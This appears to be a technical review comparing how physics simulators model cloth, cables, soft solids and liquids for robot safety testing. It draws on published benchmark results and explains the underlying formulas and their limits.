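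The team scored each simulation by measuring the distance from every simulated point to the nearest recorded one, adding up the differences along the three axes. The Chamfer distance is the average of these distances, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest. The table gives both, in that order.

| Fabric and task | MuJoCo | Bullet | Flex | SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel, fast | 0.079 / 0.167 | 0.155 / 0.206 | 0.168 / 0.277 | 0.078 / 0.194 |
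| Chequered rag, fast | 0.067 / 0.154 | 0.119 / 0.242 | 0.164 / 0.280 | 0.068 / 0.178 |
| Linen rag, fast | 0.071 / 0.154 | 0.116 / 0.235 | 0.160 / 0.281 | 0.061 / 0.150 |
| Towel, slow | 0.079 / 0.182 | 0.097 / 0.243 | 0.080 / 0.169 | 0.089 / 0.174 |
| Chequered rag, slow | 0.076 / 0.186 | 0.094 / 0.243 | 0.072 / 0.171 | 0.102 / 0.198 |
| Linen rag, slow | 0.083 / 0.177 | 0.078 / 0.182 | 0.075 / 0.148 | 0.073 / 0.137 |

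The paper gives no unit. Metres would fit the size of the cloths, and 0.079 would then be about 8 centimetres.

Blanco-Mulero and colleagues conclude that all four engines did well on the slow task but none precisely matched the fast one. On the fast task, MuJoCo and SOFA had roughly half the average error of Bullet and Flex. Only MuJoCo followed the towel's fling closely, and Bullet's cloth became unstable partway through.

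The praise for the slow task is based more on how the simulated cloth looked than on the scores. MuJoCo's average error over the three fabrics was 0.079 on the slow task and 0.072 on the fast one. On the slow task, the average distance the team measured between any two real fabrics was at most 0.024, a third of the smallest simulation error. Even on the fast task, every engine's error was larger than the distances between the real fabrics. Part of this gap may be due to the camera, which can't see into folds, so a simulated point there counts as an error even if it is in the right place.

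The scores also overstate the engines' accuracy because the team fitted and scored them on the same recordings, as the cube study's team did. For each fabric and task, it ran two search methods, for up to 500 rounds each, to find the settings with the lowest Chamfer distance. Those settings may not carry over even to another timestep. MuJoCo and Bullet became unstable at 10 steps a second. With shorter steps, MuJoCo improved a great deal, but Flex and SOFA stayed the same or got worse.

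### Whether newer engines do better

Newer engines do better on slow motion. In *Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a finite-element solver, took stretch and bending stiffness from laboratory tests, and repeated both tasks with the chequered rag. Its average error on the slow task was 0.039, against 0.072 for Flex, the best of the earlier engines. On the fling it was 0.062, against 0.067 for MuJoCo, a difference much smaller than the spread between runs. They attribute the small gain to noise in the recorded corner positions.

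They also recorded seven garments, including a coat, a hoodie and a pleated skirt, as robot arms grasped, folded and flung them. When the simulation moved the held points directly, their solver had a lower average error than PyBullet and Isaac Sim in all 21 combinations of garment and action. Its error was largest during flinging for every garment. The team fitted friction and damping on one garment, rather than measuring them, and used the same values for the rest.

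Fitting a simulator to recordings of slow or simple motion doesn't ensure that it models fast motion accurately. In *Can Real-to-Sim Approaches Capture Dynamic Fabric Behavior for Robotic Fabric Manipulation?*, Ru, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) estimated the properties of five fabrics by lifting them, stretching them and blowing wind at them, then tested the estimates on folding, flinging and shaking. Both the engine and the estimation method made a significant difference, and the method that did best on slow tasks was limited on fast ones. A more physically based model isn't necessarily more accurate. In *GAUGE*, by Wang and colleagues, the finite-element cloth in Isaac Sim had by far the largest error on flung satin.

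#### Letting go of a T-shirt

When a simulated gripper must hold cloth by friction, whether the grasp works matters more than errors in the cloth's shape. For *FabricBench*, Hu and colleagues recorded one motion with which two real arms reliably grasp, hold and release a T-shirt. They replayed it 45 times in simulation, with the shirt in 15 slightly different positions.

| Cloth simulation | Grasped | Held | Released | Became unstable |
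|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Sim, PBD | 3 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Newton, VBD | 39 | 39 | 0 | 12 |
| Newton, Style3D | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Style3D with the team's own contact model | 45 | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Style3D is a cloth solver whose developers took part in the study. In both of Newton's standard solvers, the gripper's fingers sank into the fabric and stayed there after the gripper opened, so the shirt kept hanging from it. A tester would record a snag that didn't happen on the real robot. The team's version checks each whole triangle of the cloth mesh against the finger, not just the corners, so a thin finger can't slip between them. It also stores where each contact first stuck, which prevents slow slipping at the contact.

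The team chose the comparison and built the solver that performed best, but it also retested Isaac Sim with the fingertips lowered 15 millimetres below the table surface. The gripper then formed a grasp at 3 of 19 positions. *SimWeaver* (2026), which builds on the RGBench solver, reports the same two faults: a failed grasp in Isaac Sim and visible penetration with VBD.

Older benchmarks avoid the problem by attaching the cloth to the gripper. According to *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), SoftGym attaches the nearest particle of cloth to the robot's picker and scores a fold by the distance between the two halves. Attached cloth can't slip out gradually, and it stays attached until a rule releases it. When Hu and colleagues switched to such a rule, one policy lifted silk in 9 of 50 attempts, down from 19, because small changes in the gripper command kept releasing the cloth.

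They also ran the policy π0.5 on a real robot after fine-tuning it only on simulated demonstrations. Across six tasks, it succeeded in 77% of simulated attempts on average and 60% of real ones. The simulated rate was higher for every task, from folding a T-shirt (36% simulated, 35% real) to lifting silk (98% simulated, 70% real). The tasks had nearly the same order of difficulty in simulation and on the real robot, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but with 20 real attempts per task, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 0.99.

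### Chains and rods

Most robot simulators model a cable as a chain of short rigid links connected by ball joints, with a spring at each joint. The user sets each joint's damping and its stiffness in bending and twisting, and the engine computes the position of every link. A joint needs a bending stiffness of α/ℓ, where α is the cable's bending stiffness and ℓ is the length of each link, so a modeller who halves the link length without doubling the joint stiffness gets a cable that is too limp.

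Discrete elastic rods start from the energy of a real elastic rod:

E = Σ (α·κ² + β·m²)/(2·ℓ)

where κ is the bend at each joint, m the twist there, and β the twisting stiffness. For a uniform cable, α and β follow from the material and the cross-section. The model couples bending and twisting, which is why a twisted cable throws itself into loops. It usually treats twist as spreading along the cable instantly, and it leaves out permanent kinks. Cosserat rods also include stretching and shearing but need far shorter timesteps, of around 10 microseconds.

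Chen, Bretl and Pham (2023), in *Accurate Simulation and Parameter Identification of Deformable Linear Objects*, added discrete elastic rods to MuJoCo and compared them with its built-in cable model. In one test, they twisted a simulated ring of cable until it buckled out of its plane. In theory, this happens at 2π·√3·α/β radians, where α is the bending stiffness and β is the twisting stiffness, or about 1.7 turns if the two are equal. The rod model's average error in this test was a sixteenth of the built-in model's.

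They then compared both models with three real cables, one of silicone rubber and two with copper cores. A robot arm held a 40-centimetre length of each in four twisted poses. The stiffnesses came from separate tests on a hanging loop, so the models were not fitted to these poses. The rod model's average error stayed below 5% of the cable's length, or 2 centimetres. The built-in cable was usually somewhat less accurate, and in two cases it was badly wrong because waves of twist kept running back and forth along it. In one of those cases, the real cable formed a loop near its end while the simulated loop appeared near the middle, so an arm that avoided the simulated loop could reach into the real one.

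#### A fit that didn't carry over

The models differ much more in fast motion. In *DeformX*, Yang, Fei and colleagues (2026) shook a 2-metre rope with a robot arm, recorded 20 markers along it, and fitted both a chain of links in Isaac Sim and a Cosserat rod to the recording. The two models fitted about equally well. The team then trained a policy in each simulator to swing the rope's tip at a target, and repeated each learned motion ten times on the real arm. The table shows how close the tip came to the target, in centimetres.

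| Target | Chain, simulated | Chain, real | Rod, simulated | Rod, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 15.1 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 30.4 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

A tester who checked the chain only against the shaking rope would have trusted it to within 5 centimetres, but the real tip missed by up to 30 centimetres. Although the comparison covers only three targets and Yang and colleagues developed the rod simulator, the gap is large compared with the variation between repeats.

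Even with a good model, accuracy depends on knowing the particular rope's properties. In *Wiggle and Go! System Identification for Zero-Shot Dynamic Rope Manipulation* (2026), motions planned for 100 simulated ropes missed their targets by an average of 1.4 centimetres when the planner used each rope's true properties, and 16.3 centimetres when it used those of another plausible rope. Researchers therefore measure each rope first. *Point It, Strike It* (2026) uses eight real swings per new rope to fit 11 parameters. In *Real2Sim2Real* (2021), a robot slid the free end of a cable across a surface towards a target. Policies trained on a mix of real trials and tuned simulations, in PyBullet and two versions of Isaac Gym, had median errors of 8% to 14% of the cable's length.

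Taut or slow-moving cables are easier to simulate. *CaRoSaC* (2025) simulated a robot that hangs from cables and predicted its position with average errors under 2% of the workspace's width along each axis. *SILO* (2026) runs a simulation alongside a real robot that routes cables through holders, and its method assumes that nothing moves much between commands.

### Snags, tangles and pulled cables

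Most of these studies measure where cloth or a cable goes. A tester studying accidents also needs to know whether the cloth or cable catches on something and how hard it then pulls.

| Event | Closest measurement | What nobody measured |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper snags cloth | Release of a T-shirt, real and simulated | Force on the cloth |
| Cable tangles or knots | Shapes of twisted cables | How often tangles form |
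| Cable pulls an object off a table | A fabric bag lifting a snack bar | When the object starts to move, and how fast |
| Swinging cable hits an object | Distance of a rope's tip from a target | Force of the hit |

Tangles depend on small details of contact. Yang and colleagues tied a simple knot in a real wire and a simulated one, twisted both, and saw the same sequence of shapes, but they compared them only by eye. *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026) discusses a robot that throws a knot into a rope. The robot's simple chain model gets the rope's path wrong, so the robot adjusts its throw over real trials until the rope is in the right state when it first touches itself. This method works for an intended knot, but it doesn't help a tester estimate how often a cable tangles by accident, because there is no particular moment of contact to correct.

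The friction coefficient matters even more in a snag than in a grasp. A cable wrapped around a table leg through an angle θ can hold a pull of up to e^(μθ) times the tension at its other end, where μ is the friction coefficient. For one full turn, this factor is 6.6 when μ is 0.3 and 12.3 when μ is 0.4, so setting μ too high by 0.1 nearly doubles the pull at which the cable slips free. The cube study's fitted values for Bullet had errors larger than 0.1.

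The pulled mug is a simpler case, provided that the engine applies forces in both directions. In Newton's standard Style3D solver, rigid objects can move the cloth, but the cloth exerts no force on them. When Hu and colleagues removed the return force from their own version, the bag rose but the snack bar stayed on the table in all 20 runs. A cable simulated in this way could never pull anything off a table, so a test would show no accidents of this kind.

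If the simulator applies forces in both directions, the cable's stiffness has little effect on whether the mug moves. The empty mug starts to slide at about 1.2 newtons if its friction coefficient is 0.4. A cable with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre reaches that force after stretching by 0.1 millimetres, and one that is a hundred times too soft reaches it after 12 millimetres. The outcome depends on how much slack the cable has and whether the arm catches it. For slow motion, the rod models predict a cable's shape to within a few centimetres. Predictions of how fast the mug then leaves the table are untested. The closest real data are *GAUGE*'s recordings of a cloth being pulled from under rigid objects, but Wang and colleagues did not simulate those experiments.

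## Soft solids

Soft solids such as peaches, foam cushions and tofu deform throughout their volume, whereas cloth is nearly all surface. A tight grip can bruise a peach's flesh without marking its skin. The physics engine therefore has to calculate how every part of the object deforms and how hard it pushes on the parts around it. Engines can get the shape about right and the internal forces badly wrong, because the forces depend on stiffness values that few researchers measure.

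### Stiffness in two numbers

Strain is a change in length divided by the original length, and stress is force per unit area. Young's modulus, E, is the stress divided by the strain when a sample is free to bulge sideways. If a gripper squeezes a block of height h and cross-section A by a distance δ, the force is

F = E·A·δ/h

Squeezing a 3-centimetre cube by 3 millimetres takes 0.27 newtons if the modulus is 3,000 pascals (a soft jelly), 0.9 newtons at 10,000 pascals (tofu) and 90 newtons at a million pascals (soft rubber).

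An error in the modulus affects a damage score differently depending on how the gripper closes. If the gripper closes to a set width, a modulus that is half the real value halves both the force and the stress. If it closes until it reaches a set force, the same error leaves the average stress correct but doubles the deformation.

Poisson's ratio, ν, describes the bulging. A block with a ratio of 0.45 that becomes 10% shorter also becomes 4.5% wider, and at 0.5 small deformations leave the volume unchanged. The ratio matters most when something prevents the bulging, as in a thin pad glued between two plates. The pad is then stiffer by a factor of

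(1 − ν)/((1 + ν)·(1 − 2·ν))

which is 2.1 for a ratio of 0.4, 3.8 for 0.45 and 17 for 0.49.

### The finite element method

The finite element method (FEM) divides a solid into small elements, usually tetrahedra, whose corners are called nodes. *TaCauchy* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models the gel pad of a touch sensor with 1,920 tetrahedra, whose edges are about 0.7 millimetres long where objects press on the pad and longer elsewhere.

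At each timestep, the engine compares each element's current shape with its original shape. The result is a matrix, F, that turns every original edge into the current one. For small deformations, the strain is

ε = (F + Fᵀ)/2 − I

where I is the identity matrix. This formula mistakes rotation for strain, so an object that merely tips by 10 degrees appears to shrink by 1.5% in two directions. Corotational methods, such as the one in PhysX, remove the rotation first.

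A material law then converts strain to stress. The simplest is

σ = 2·G·ε + λ·tr(ε)·I

Here tr(ε) is the relative change in volume, and G and λ follow from the two elastic numbers:

G = E/(2·(1 + ν)), λ = E·ν/((1 + ν)·(1 − 2·ν))

The engine multiplies the stress by the area and direction of each face of the element to get the force on that face, then applies a third of that force to each of the face's corners. At every node, it adds up these forces along with gravity and contact forces, then moves the node.

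FEM suits objects that stay in one piece, such as rubber fingertips, foam padding and firm fruit. Under very large deformations, elements can turn inside out, which *GRIP* (2025) lists as a cause of failed simulations. The engine must also rebuild the mesh when the object is cut, as *CRESSim-MPM* (2025) notes for surgical tissue.

### The material point method

The material point method (MPM) represents the object as particles that carry mass, velocity and their own record of deformation. At each step, the engine does the following:

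1. It spreads the particles' mass and momentum onto a regular grid.
2. It computes the stress in each particle with a material law, as in FEM, and adds the resulting forces at the grid points.
3. It updates the grid velocities and applies contact with the gripper and the table.
4. It transfers the velocities back to the particles, moves them, updates their deformation and clears the grid.

Because no particle has fixed neighbours, the object can flow, fold or break apart without a new mesh. *EMPM* (2026) uses the method for plasticine, bread dough and pita bread as well as elastic toys. But particles stop pulling on each other once they are a few grid cells apart, so a simulated object can tear because of the grid spacing rather than the strength of the material.

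Most versions of MPM also need very short timesteps, because a pressure wave must not cross a grid cell within one step. In tofu, the wave travels at roughly 5 metres a second, so cells of 1 millimetre need steps of about 0.2 milliseconds. A material with a hundred times the modulus needs steps a tenth as long. Modellers can save a lot of computing time by entering a modulus that is too low, but this makes the simulated stresses too low.

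The finite element method (FEM) and the material point method (MPM) can both be accurate if the material is simple and the load is steady. *Towards end-to-end co-design for one-shot printable task-specific soft robots* (2026) compared simulations with a real soft beam that bent under load. The average error was 0.30 millimetres for three-dimensional FEM and 0.39 millimetres for a two-dimensional MPM model that let the beam change width. An MPM model that held the width fixed made the beam too stiff, and the error rose to 1.1 millimetres.

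### What simple elastic laws leave out

An elastic law returns all the energy that went into squeezing an object, and its stress depends only on the current shape. Real foam, fruit and flesh push back harder when something squeezes them quickly, and they push back less while the gripper opens than while it closes. Adding a viscous term covers part of both effects:

σ = E·ε + η·(rate of strain)

Suppose E is 10,000 pascals and η is 1,000 pascal-seconds. At 10% strain, the stress is 1,100 pascals if the gripper took one second to reach it and 2,000 pascals if it took a tenth of a second. When the gripper opens at the slower speed, the stress at the same strain is 900 pascals. A modulus measured in a slow laboratory test would therefore underestimate the load from a fast grab.

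Elastic laws also leave out permanent deformation. In *Single-View RGB-D Force–Deformation Estimation for Robotic Manipulation of Elasto-Plastic Materials* (2026), a robot pushes a tool into modelling dough, withdraws it, and measures the dent that remains. A purely elastic simulation would leave no dent. The object will look undamaged at the end of such a simulation however hard the robot squeezed it, so the test has to record the peak deformation or stress during the trial.

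### Pressing on a manikin

Researchers can check a model of a soft object by pushing on the real object and plotting force against the depth of the dent. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, did this for a simulation of a robot washing a person. A real Franka arm pushed on the forearm and abdomen of a medical manikin while the team recorded force and position. The simulated flesh is a flexible shell anchored to the bones by damped springs. The team repeated the pushes in simulation and adjusted the flesh until its curves matched the measured ones.

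The match doesn't cover the whole benchmark, because the upper arm, which accounts for 40 of the 140 runs per controller, reuses the forearm's settings. He and colleagues judged the match by overlaying the curves and give no error figure. They didn't measure how the manikin recovers after a push, so the energy lost on unloading is untested. A manikin may also be softer or harder than a person.

Such errors could change the benchmark's results, because success rates depend on the force limit. One controller, in which a language model chooses among scripted movements, completed 72.9% of the runs. This fell to 56.4% when He and colleagues counted only runs in which it touched the correct body part and the peak force stayed below 35% of published pain thresholds, a limit of 35 newtons on the arm and 21 on the abdomen. The rate was 35.0% with the limit at 20% of the thresholds and 71.4% with the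 limit at 70%.

Whether a run meets the limit depends only on the ratio of its peak force to that limit, so these figures also show how errors in the simulated forces would change the score. If real forces were 1.75 times the simulated ones and the motions stayed the same, the controller's score under the 35% limit would be 35.0% instead of 56.4%. If real forces were half the simulated ones, it would be 71.4%. A second controller, VoxPoser, touched the body with a median peak force of only 1.5 newtons and scored 27.9% under every limit from 20% to 100%, so even a large error in stiffness would not change its score.

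### A touch sensor under known loads

Zhao and colleagues compared their simulated gel pad with the pad in a real GelSight Mini, which has a camera behind it. A robot pressed a 5-millimetre-wide cylinder into the real pad at six loads from 1.26 to 4.73 newtons, measured with a force sensor. In simulation, they lowered the cylinder until the computed force was within 0.08 newtons of the measured one, then compared the simulated and real camera images. The average similarity was 0.94, on a scale where identical images score 1, and it fell slightly as the load rose.

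This comparison supports the simulated shape of the dent, but it is a weak test of force because Zhao and colleagues set the simulated force to the measured value. They didn't report whether the cylinder sank equally deep in both cases. If the simulated gel were too soft, the cylinder would have sunk deeper at the same force, and the error could have been detected only from a difference in the images. They also note that real gel wears and that its response depends on earlier loading, but their model includes neither effect.

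Their stress formula needs care too. As printed, it is

σ = (G/J)·F·Fᵀ + λ·(J − 1)·I

where J is the current volume divided by the original. In an undeformed pad, J is 1 and F is the identity matrix, which leaves a tension of G where the stress should be zero. Anyone who reuses the formula for pressures should subtract G·I.

### Digital twins from video

A digital twin is a simulated copy of one particular object. PhysTwin, a widely used method, models the object as a dense network of masses and springs, then adjusts the stiffness of each spring until the simulated motion matches a video of a person handling the real object.

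Zhang, Sha and colleagues tested whether policies succeed as often in such twins as in reality (*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, 2025). A robot arm had to pack a plush sloth into a small box and thread a rope through a clip. The team trained four types of policy on real demonstrations only, saved versions at several stages of training, and ran each version on the real arm and in simulation from the same 20 starting positions (27 for the rope). The table gives the correlation between real and simulated success rates.

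| Simulation | Plush toy | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted springs, corrected colours | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| One stiffness for all springs | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Fitted springs, uncorrected colours | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Isaac Lab | Not stable enough to test | 0.24 |

Fitting the springs clearly helped with the toy, but for the rope, the colours of the rendered images mattered more than the fitted stiffness. These are good results for choosing between policies, although with 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 73%.

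The scores don't test the forces, because a trial succeeded whenever the toy ended up in the box. Video alone can't determine the forces either. When two hands slowly squeeze an object, its shape depends on how stiff its parts are relative to one another, so doubling the stiffness of every spring would double the force without changing the video. Faster motion or sagging under a known weight gives some information about absolute stiffness, but *EgoPhys* (2026) notes that a short interaction only weakly constrains the stiffness of each part. *HermiteTwin* (2026) calls its fitted parameters "effective values", because a change in stiffness, friction, rest shape or the attachment to the gripper can be partly offset by changes in the others.

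An evenly connected network of plain springs has a Poisson's ratio of about 0.25 whatever the springs' stiffness, so it can't bulge like jelly or flesh when squeezed. *MorphTwin* (2026) adds separate control over changes in volume. On synthetic objects with known properties, its error was 76% lower than PhysTwin's for Poisson's ratio and 22% lower for Young's modulus.

### Training a robot to keep stress low

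Simulated stress can still help compare one grip with another. In *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects with Stress-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained policies to pick up and push tofu simulated with MPM in Genesis. Training penalized each policy for the von Mises stress in the tofu, a single number for how strongly the stress distorts the material. The penalty combined the average over all particles with the median of the most stressed tenth, because a firm grip and a pinch at one corner can produce the same average.

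With the penalty alone, the policy never picked up the tofu, because the easiest way to avoid stressing it was not to touch it. Adding 20 human demonstrations solved this. The team also tried a full version that trained on a rigid block first.

The policies then ran on a real arm without further training. A camera can't measure stress, so the team had the arm pick up a foam cube soaked with 21 grams of water and weighed the foam before and after. The table shows these results alongside the simulated stress in a tofu cube.

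| Policy | Average stress, simulated tofu | Peak stress, simulated tofu | Water lost, real foam | Real foam picked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,354 Pa | 20,018 Pa | 42% | 10 of 10 |
| Penalty, demonstrations and rigid practice | 1,981 Pa | 15,107 Pa | 22% | 9 of 10 |
| Penalty and demonstrations | 1,505 Pa | 12,766 Pa | 10% | 10 of 10 |

The policies rank in the same order in simulation and reality, which is encouraging, though three policies would match by chance one time in six. The size of the effect differs, since simulated stress falls by 36% between the top and bottom rows while water loss falls by 76%. On real tofu, both policies trained with the penalty and demonstrations succeeded without visible damage, while the others damaged the tofu or failed. Ikemura and colleagues didn't repeat the tofu trials, to avoid wasting food.

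These results don't establish the load at which tofu breaks, because the team never measured it and the simulated stresses are implausible as absolute values. For a tofu cylinder, the full version's peak stress was 16,915 pascals, although the simulated modulus was at most 10,000 pascals. If stress were proportional to strain, that would mean a strain of about 170%, far more than tofu could survive, yet the real cylinder stayed whole. Peak stresses also rise with finer particles or elements, because in theory the stress under the sharp edge of a rigid finger is infinite.

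The ranking of policies by stress is more reliable than the stress values themselves, because an error that scales every policy's stress by the same factor doesn't change their order. A tester could use such a simulation to choose the gentler policy, but would need tests on real tofu to set a safe limit.

### Stiffness values that nobody measured

Ikemura and colleagues varied the tofu's modulus between 5,000 and 10,000 pascals, a range they took from a physics-teaching website. Researchers commonly use moduli they haven't measured directly. *Advances in Compliance Detection* (2025) trains a model to estimate softness by touch, using a dataset of 284 objects. The moduli treated as true in that dataset come from published tables or conversions from hardness.

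In *SoftVTBench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated pastries and other soft objects with FEM in PhysX, choosing the elasticity and friction themselves. To set a deformation limit for each object, they had a scripted gripper squeeze it more and more tightly in simulation and took the value that 90% of the stable grasps stayed under. Between 0.7% and 24% of learned policies' successes exceeded this limit, depending on the policy and the set of tasks. In one comparison, a policy with touch sensing succeeded more often than the same type of policy without it (40.0% against 37.4%), but less often when excessive squeezing counted as failure (30.4% against 33.6%). Jing and colleagues state that their limit is not a real damage threshold.

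The friction settings also make gentle handling easier. The simulated fingers have a static coefficient of at least 1.5, so each needs to press with at most a third of the object's weight. With a coefficient of 0.5, each would need to press with the full weight.

In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-6 Astra control two robot arms in 16 household tasks, with three real and three simulated trials of each. One task was to lift a jelly without crushing it. They weighed the jelly (26.4 grams) but estimated its modulus at 3,000 pascals and its Poisson's ratio at 0.45, and compared the deformation only by eye. GPT-6 Astra failed all six jelly trials. With a segment of orange, it succeeded in two of three simulated trials and all three real ones. The matching failures on the jelly are little evidence that the estimated stiffness is right, because a robot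 that fails in both settings would also fail in simulation with many other stiffness values.

The estimate of the jelly's stiffness would matter for a policy that could lift it. A cube of jelly with that mass is about 3 centimetres wide. At the simulated friction coefficient of 0.6, two fingers that cover its sides must each press with 0.22 newtons to hold it. This compresses the jelly by 8% if its modulus is 3,000 pascals and by 17% if it is 1,500, so a test that counts 10% compression as crushed would fail only the softer jelly.

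Measuring the modulus would take little equipment. *PROD* (2025) estimates it from two presses at the same spot:

E = (1 − ν²)·ΔF/(2·r·Δδ)

where r is the radius of the probe, ΔF the added force and Δδ the added depth. If someone puts the jelly on a kitchen scale and pushes a flat probe 1 centimetre wide one millimetre deeper, the reading should rise by about 4 grams for a modulus of 3,000 pascals and about 8 grams for 6,000.

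## Liquids and spills

A liquid has no shape to spring back to, so an engine can't model it as a soft solid. It has to track thousands of small portions of the liquid as they flow, separate and merge. Most robot engines, including MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake, don't do this, so they can't simulate coffee spilling from a mug. PhysX and Genesis can.

Liquids take far more computation than rigid bodies, which can each be described with a few numbers. López Guevara, Taylor and colleagues (2017) point out in *Adaptable Pouring* that many standard fluid methods are hard to extend to scenes where liquids and solids push on each other. For these reasons, many benchmarks leave out liquids. According to *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, no task in RLBench, LIBERO or RoboTwin 2.0 contains a liquid. A robot in such a benchmark can therefore turn a supposedly full cup upside down without spilling anything.

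### Stand-ins for liquid

The simplest stand-in is a rule about the container. LabUtopia, a benchmark of laboratory tasks, simulates liquid but still counts a pour as successful once the container tilts past a set angle. A spill test can reverse this rule and fail any trial in which the mug tilts too far. But the right limit depends on how full the mug is. If the robot slowly tilts a round mug, the coffee reaches the rim when

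tan θ = h/R

where θ is the tilt, R the mug's inner radius and h the height of the rim above the coffee. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, this happens at 14 degrees if the coffee starts 1 centimetre below the rim and at 37 degrees if it starts 3 centimetres below. A fixed limit of 30 degrees would pass the fuller mug after it had spilled and fail the other one before it did.

A jolt can spill coffee from an upright mug. Under a steady sideways acceleration a, the surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. In the fuller mug, the coffee reaches the rim at a steady acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared. If the acceleration starts suddenly, the surface first swings to about twice its final angle, so the coffee reaches the rim at only about 1.2 metres per second squared.

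To model this swing, some researchers treat the liquid as a pendulum and count a spill when it swings past a limit. For deep coffee in the same mug, the pendulum would be about 2 centimetres long and swing 3.4 times a second. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (2026) uses such a model to stop a robot quickly without spilling. In its simulations, a 50% error in the pendulum's length made the liquid exceed the limit by only about 2.4 degrees. When the controller ignored the liquid, the simulated surface swung by several tens of degrees, which is too far for the model to be realistic. The model can therefore help show that a careful motion won't cause a spill, but it can't predict the amount spilled by a careless motion.

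Small solid objects are another substitute for liquid, since any rigid-body engine can simulate them. According to López Guevara and colleagues, earlier researchers modeled liquid as rigid spheres and tuned the spheres' bounciness by hand. In Yu and colleagues' tests of GPT-6 Astra, the robot poured loose marbles in both simulation and reality. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't test how well the simulator models liquid. A bed of smooth marbles can slope by roughly 25 degrees before it starts to flow, so a mug filled with marbles to 1 centimetre below the rim would not spill at the 14-degree tilt that spills coffee.

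Solid pieces are a better model of food. *GRITS* (2025) simulated 4,000 attempts in Isaac Lab to scoop spheres, cubes, cones and cylinders, and trained a spill predictor on the results. Half of the attempts ended in a spill. Collecting that many real spills would have taken a lot of setup and cleaning.

### How particle methods work

A particle method divides the liquid into particles, each with a fixed mass, a position and a velocity. In smoothed-particle hydrodynamics (SPH), the engine does the following at each timestep:

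1. It finds each particle's neighbours within a set distance.
2. It estimates the density at each particle by adding up the masses nearby, giving closer neighbours more weight.
3. It converts the density to a pressure, which is higher where particles crowd together.
4. It pushes particles from high pressure towards low pressure, and adds gravity, viscosity and the forces from solid objects.
5. It updates the velocities and positions.

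The second and third steps use the formulas

ρᵢ = Σ mⱼ·W(rᵢⱼ)

pᵢ = k·(ρᵢ/ρ₀ − 1)

where ρᵢ and pᵢ are the density and pressure at particle i, mⱼ is a neighbour's mass and rᵢⱼ its distance. W is a weight that falls to zero at the edge of the neighbourhood, ρ₀ is the liquid's normal density, and k is a stiffness. Water hardly compresses, so k should be very large, but that would require extremely short timesteps. Some versions instead search at every step for the pressures that keep the density nearly constant.

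Position-based fluids use the same density sum but no pressure. As with position-based cloth, the engine shifts the particles directly, in this case until the density is close to normal. The result depends on how many corrections the solver makes. If it stops while the liquid is still 3% too dense, 300 millilitres of coffee take up only 291, and the level in the mug is almost 2 millimetres too low. Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026) explain in *MATTERIX* that Isaac Sim simulates liquids this way. The material point method can also simulate liquids.

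The basic rules don't include surface tension or wetting, the tendency of a liquid to cling to a solid. Developers can approximate surface tension by making particles attract each other, and wetting by making solids attract particles. Most simulations also leave out the air. In a real wine bottle, air has to enter as the wine leaves, which slows the flow and makes the bottle glug. A bottle simulated without air can empty too smoothly.

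RoboWorld, the collection of simulations in *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, includes a wine-pouring scene that models all of these effects and how the stream separates from the bottle's lip. AI coding agents wrote the scene, and its bottle empties at a rate that matches measurements of a real one. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* also lists ten earlier benchmarks with liquids and reports that none compared their simulated physics with real measurements.

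### The smallest possible drip

If particles sit on a cubic grid 5 millimetres apart, each represents 0.125 millilitres of liquid, so 200 millilitres of coffee needs 1,600 of them. A typical drop of water is about 0.05 millilitres, less than half the volume of one particle, so the simulation can't represent a single drop or a layer of liquid thinner than a particle.

| Particle spacing | Volume per particle | Particles in 200 ml |
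|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.125 ml | 1,600 |
| 2 mm | 0.008 ml | 25,000 |
| 1 mm | 0.001 ml | 200,000 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.000001 ml | 200 million |

RoboWorld simulates wine as 2-millimetre particles, with 93,750 in a bottle. Particles of this size can form drops, but a film of wine a tenth of a millimetre thick would require the particle size in the last row of the table. Halving the particle spacing multiplies the number of particles by eight and usually halves the longest stable timestep, so the amount of computation grows about sixteenfold.

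The volume that a particle count represents also depends on the spacing. ManiSkill2, another benchmark, counts a pour as successful only if fewer than 100 particles spill. At a spacing of 5 millimetres, 100 particles represent 12.5 millilitres, but at 2 millimetres they represent 0.8 millilitres. A tester should therefore state spill limits in millilitres.

Fast particles can also tunnel through the wall of a mug, and a test may count them as spilled. Leaving a full simulated mug standing for a minute reveals slow leaks, but detecting leaks caused by fast particles requires a pour that should spill nothing.

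### Simulated pours and real ones

For *Adaptable Pouring*, López Guevara and colleagues had a robot arm pour 200 grams of water into a cup and weighed the spilled water. They made about 500 pours, each taking around 90 seconds, mostly for refilling, weighing and cleaning up. They simulated the water in FleX, a fast position-based engine from NVIDIA whose settings don't correspond directly to physical properties.

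The researchers first adjusted the number of particles and the attraction between them until the simulated share of spilled water matched 28 real pours at various speeds and angles, and kept four more pours for checking. They then chose how fast and from where to pour into three new cups, using the simulator alone, real trials alone, or both. Choosing from real trials alone led to the least spilling on average with the easiest cup, and the combination did best with the hardest. For the third cup, the differences weren't statistically significant. The simulator was useful for finding a good pour, but measurements of real spills improved the result.

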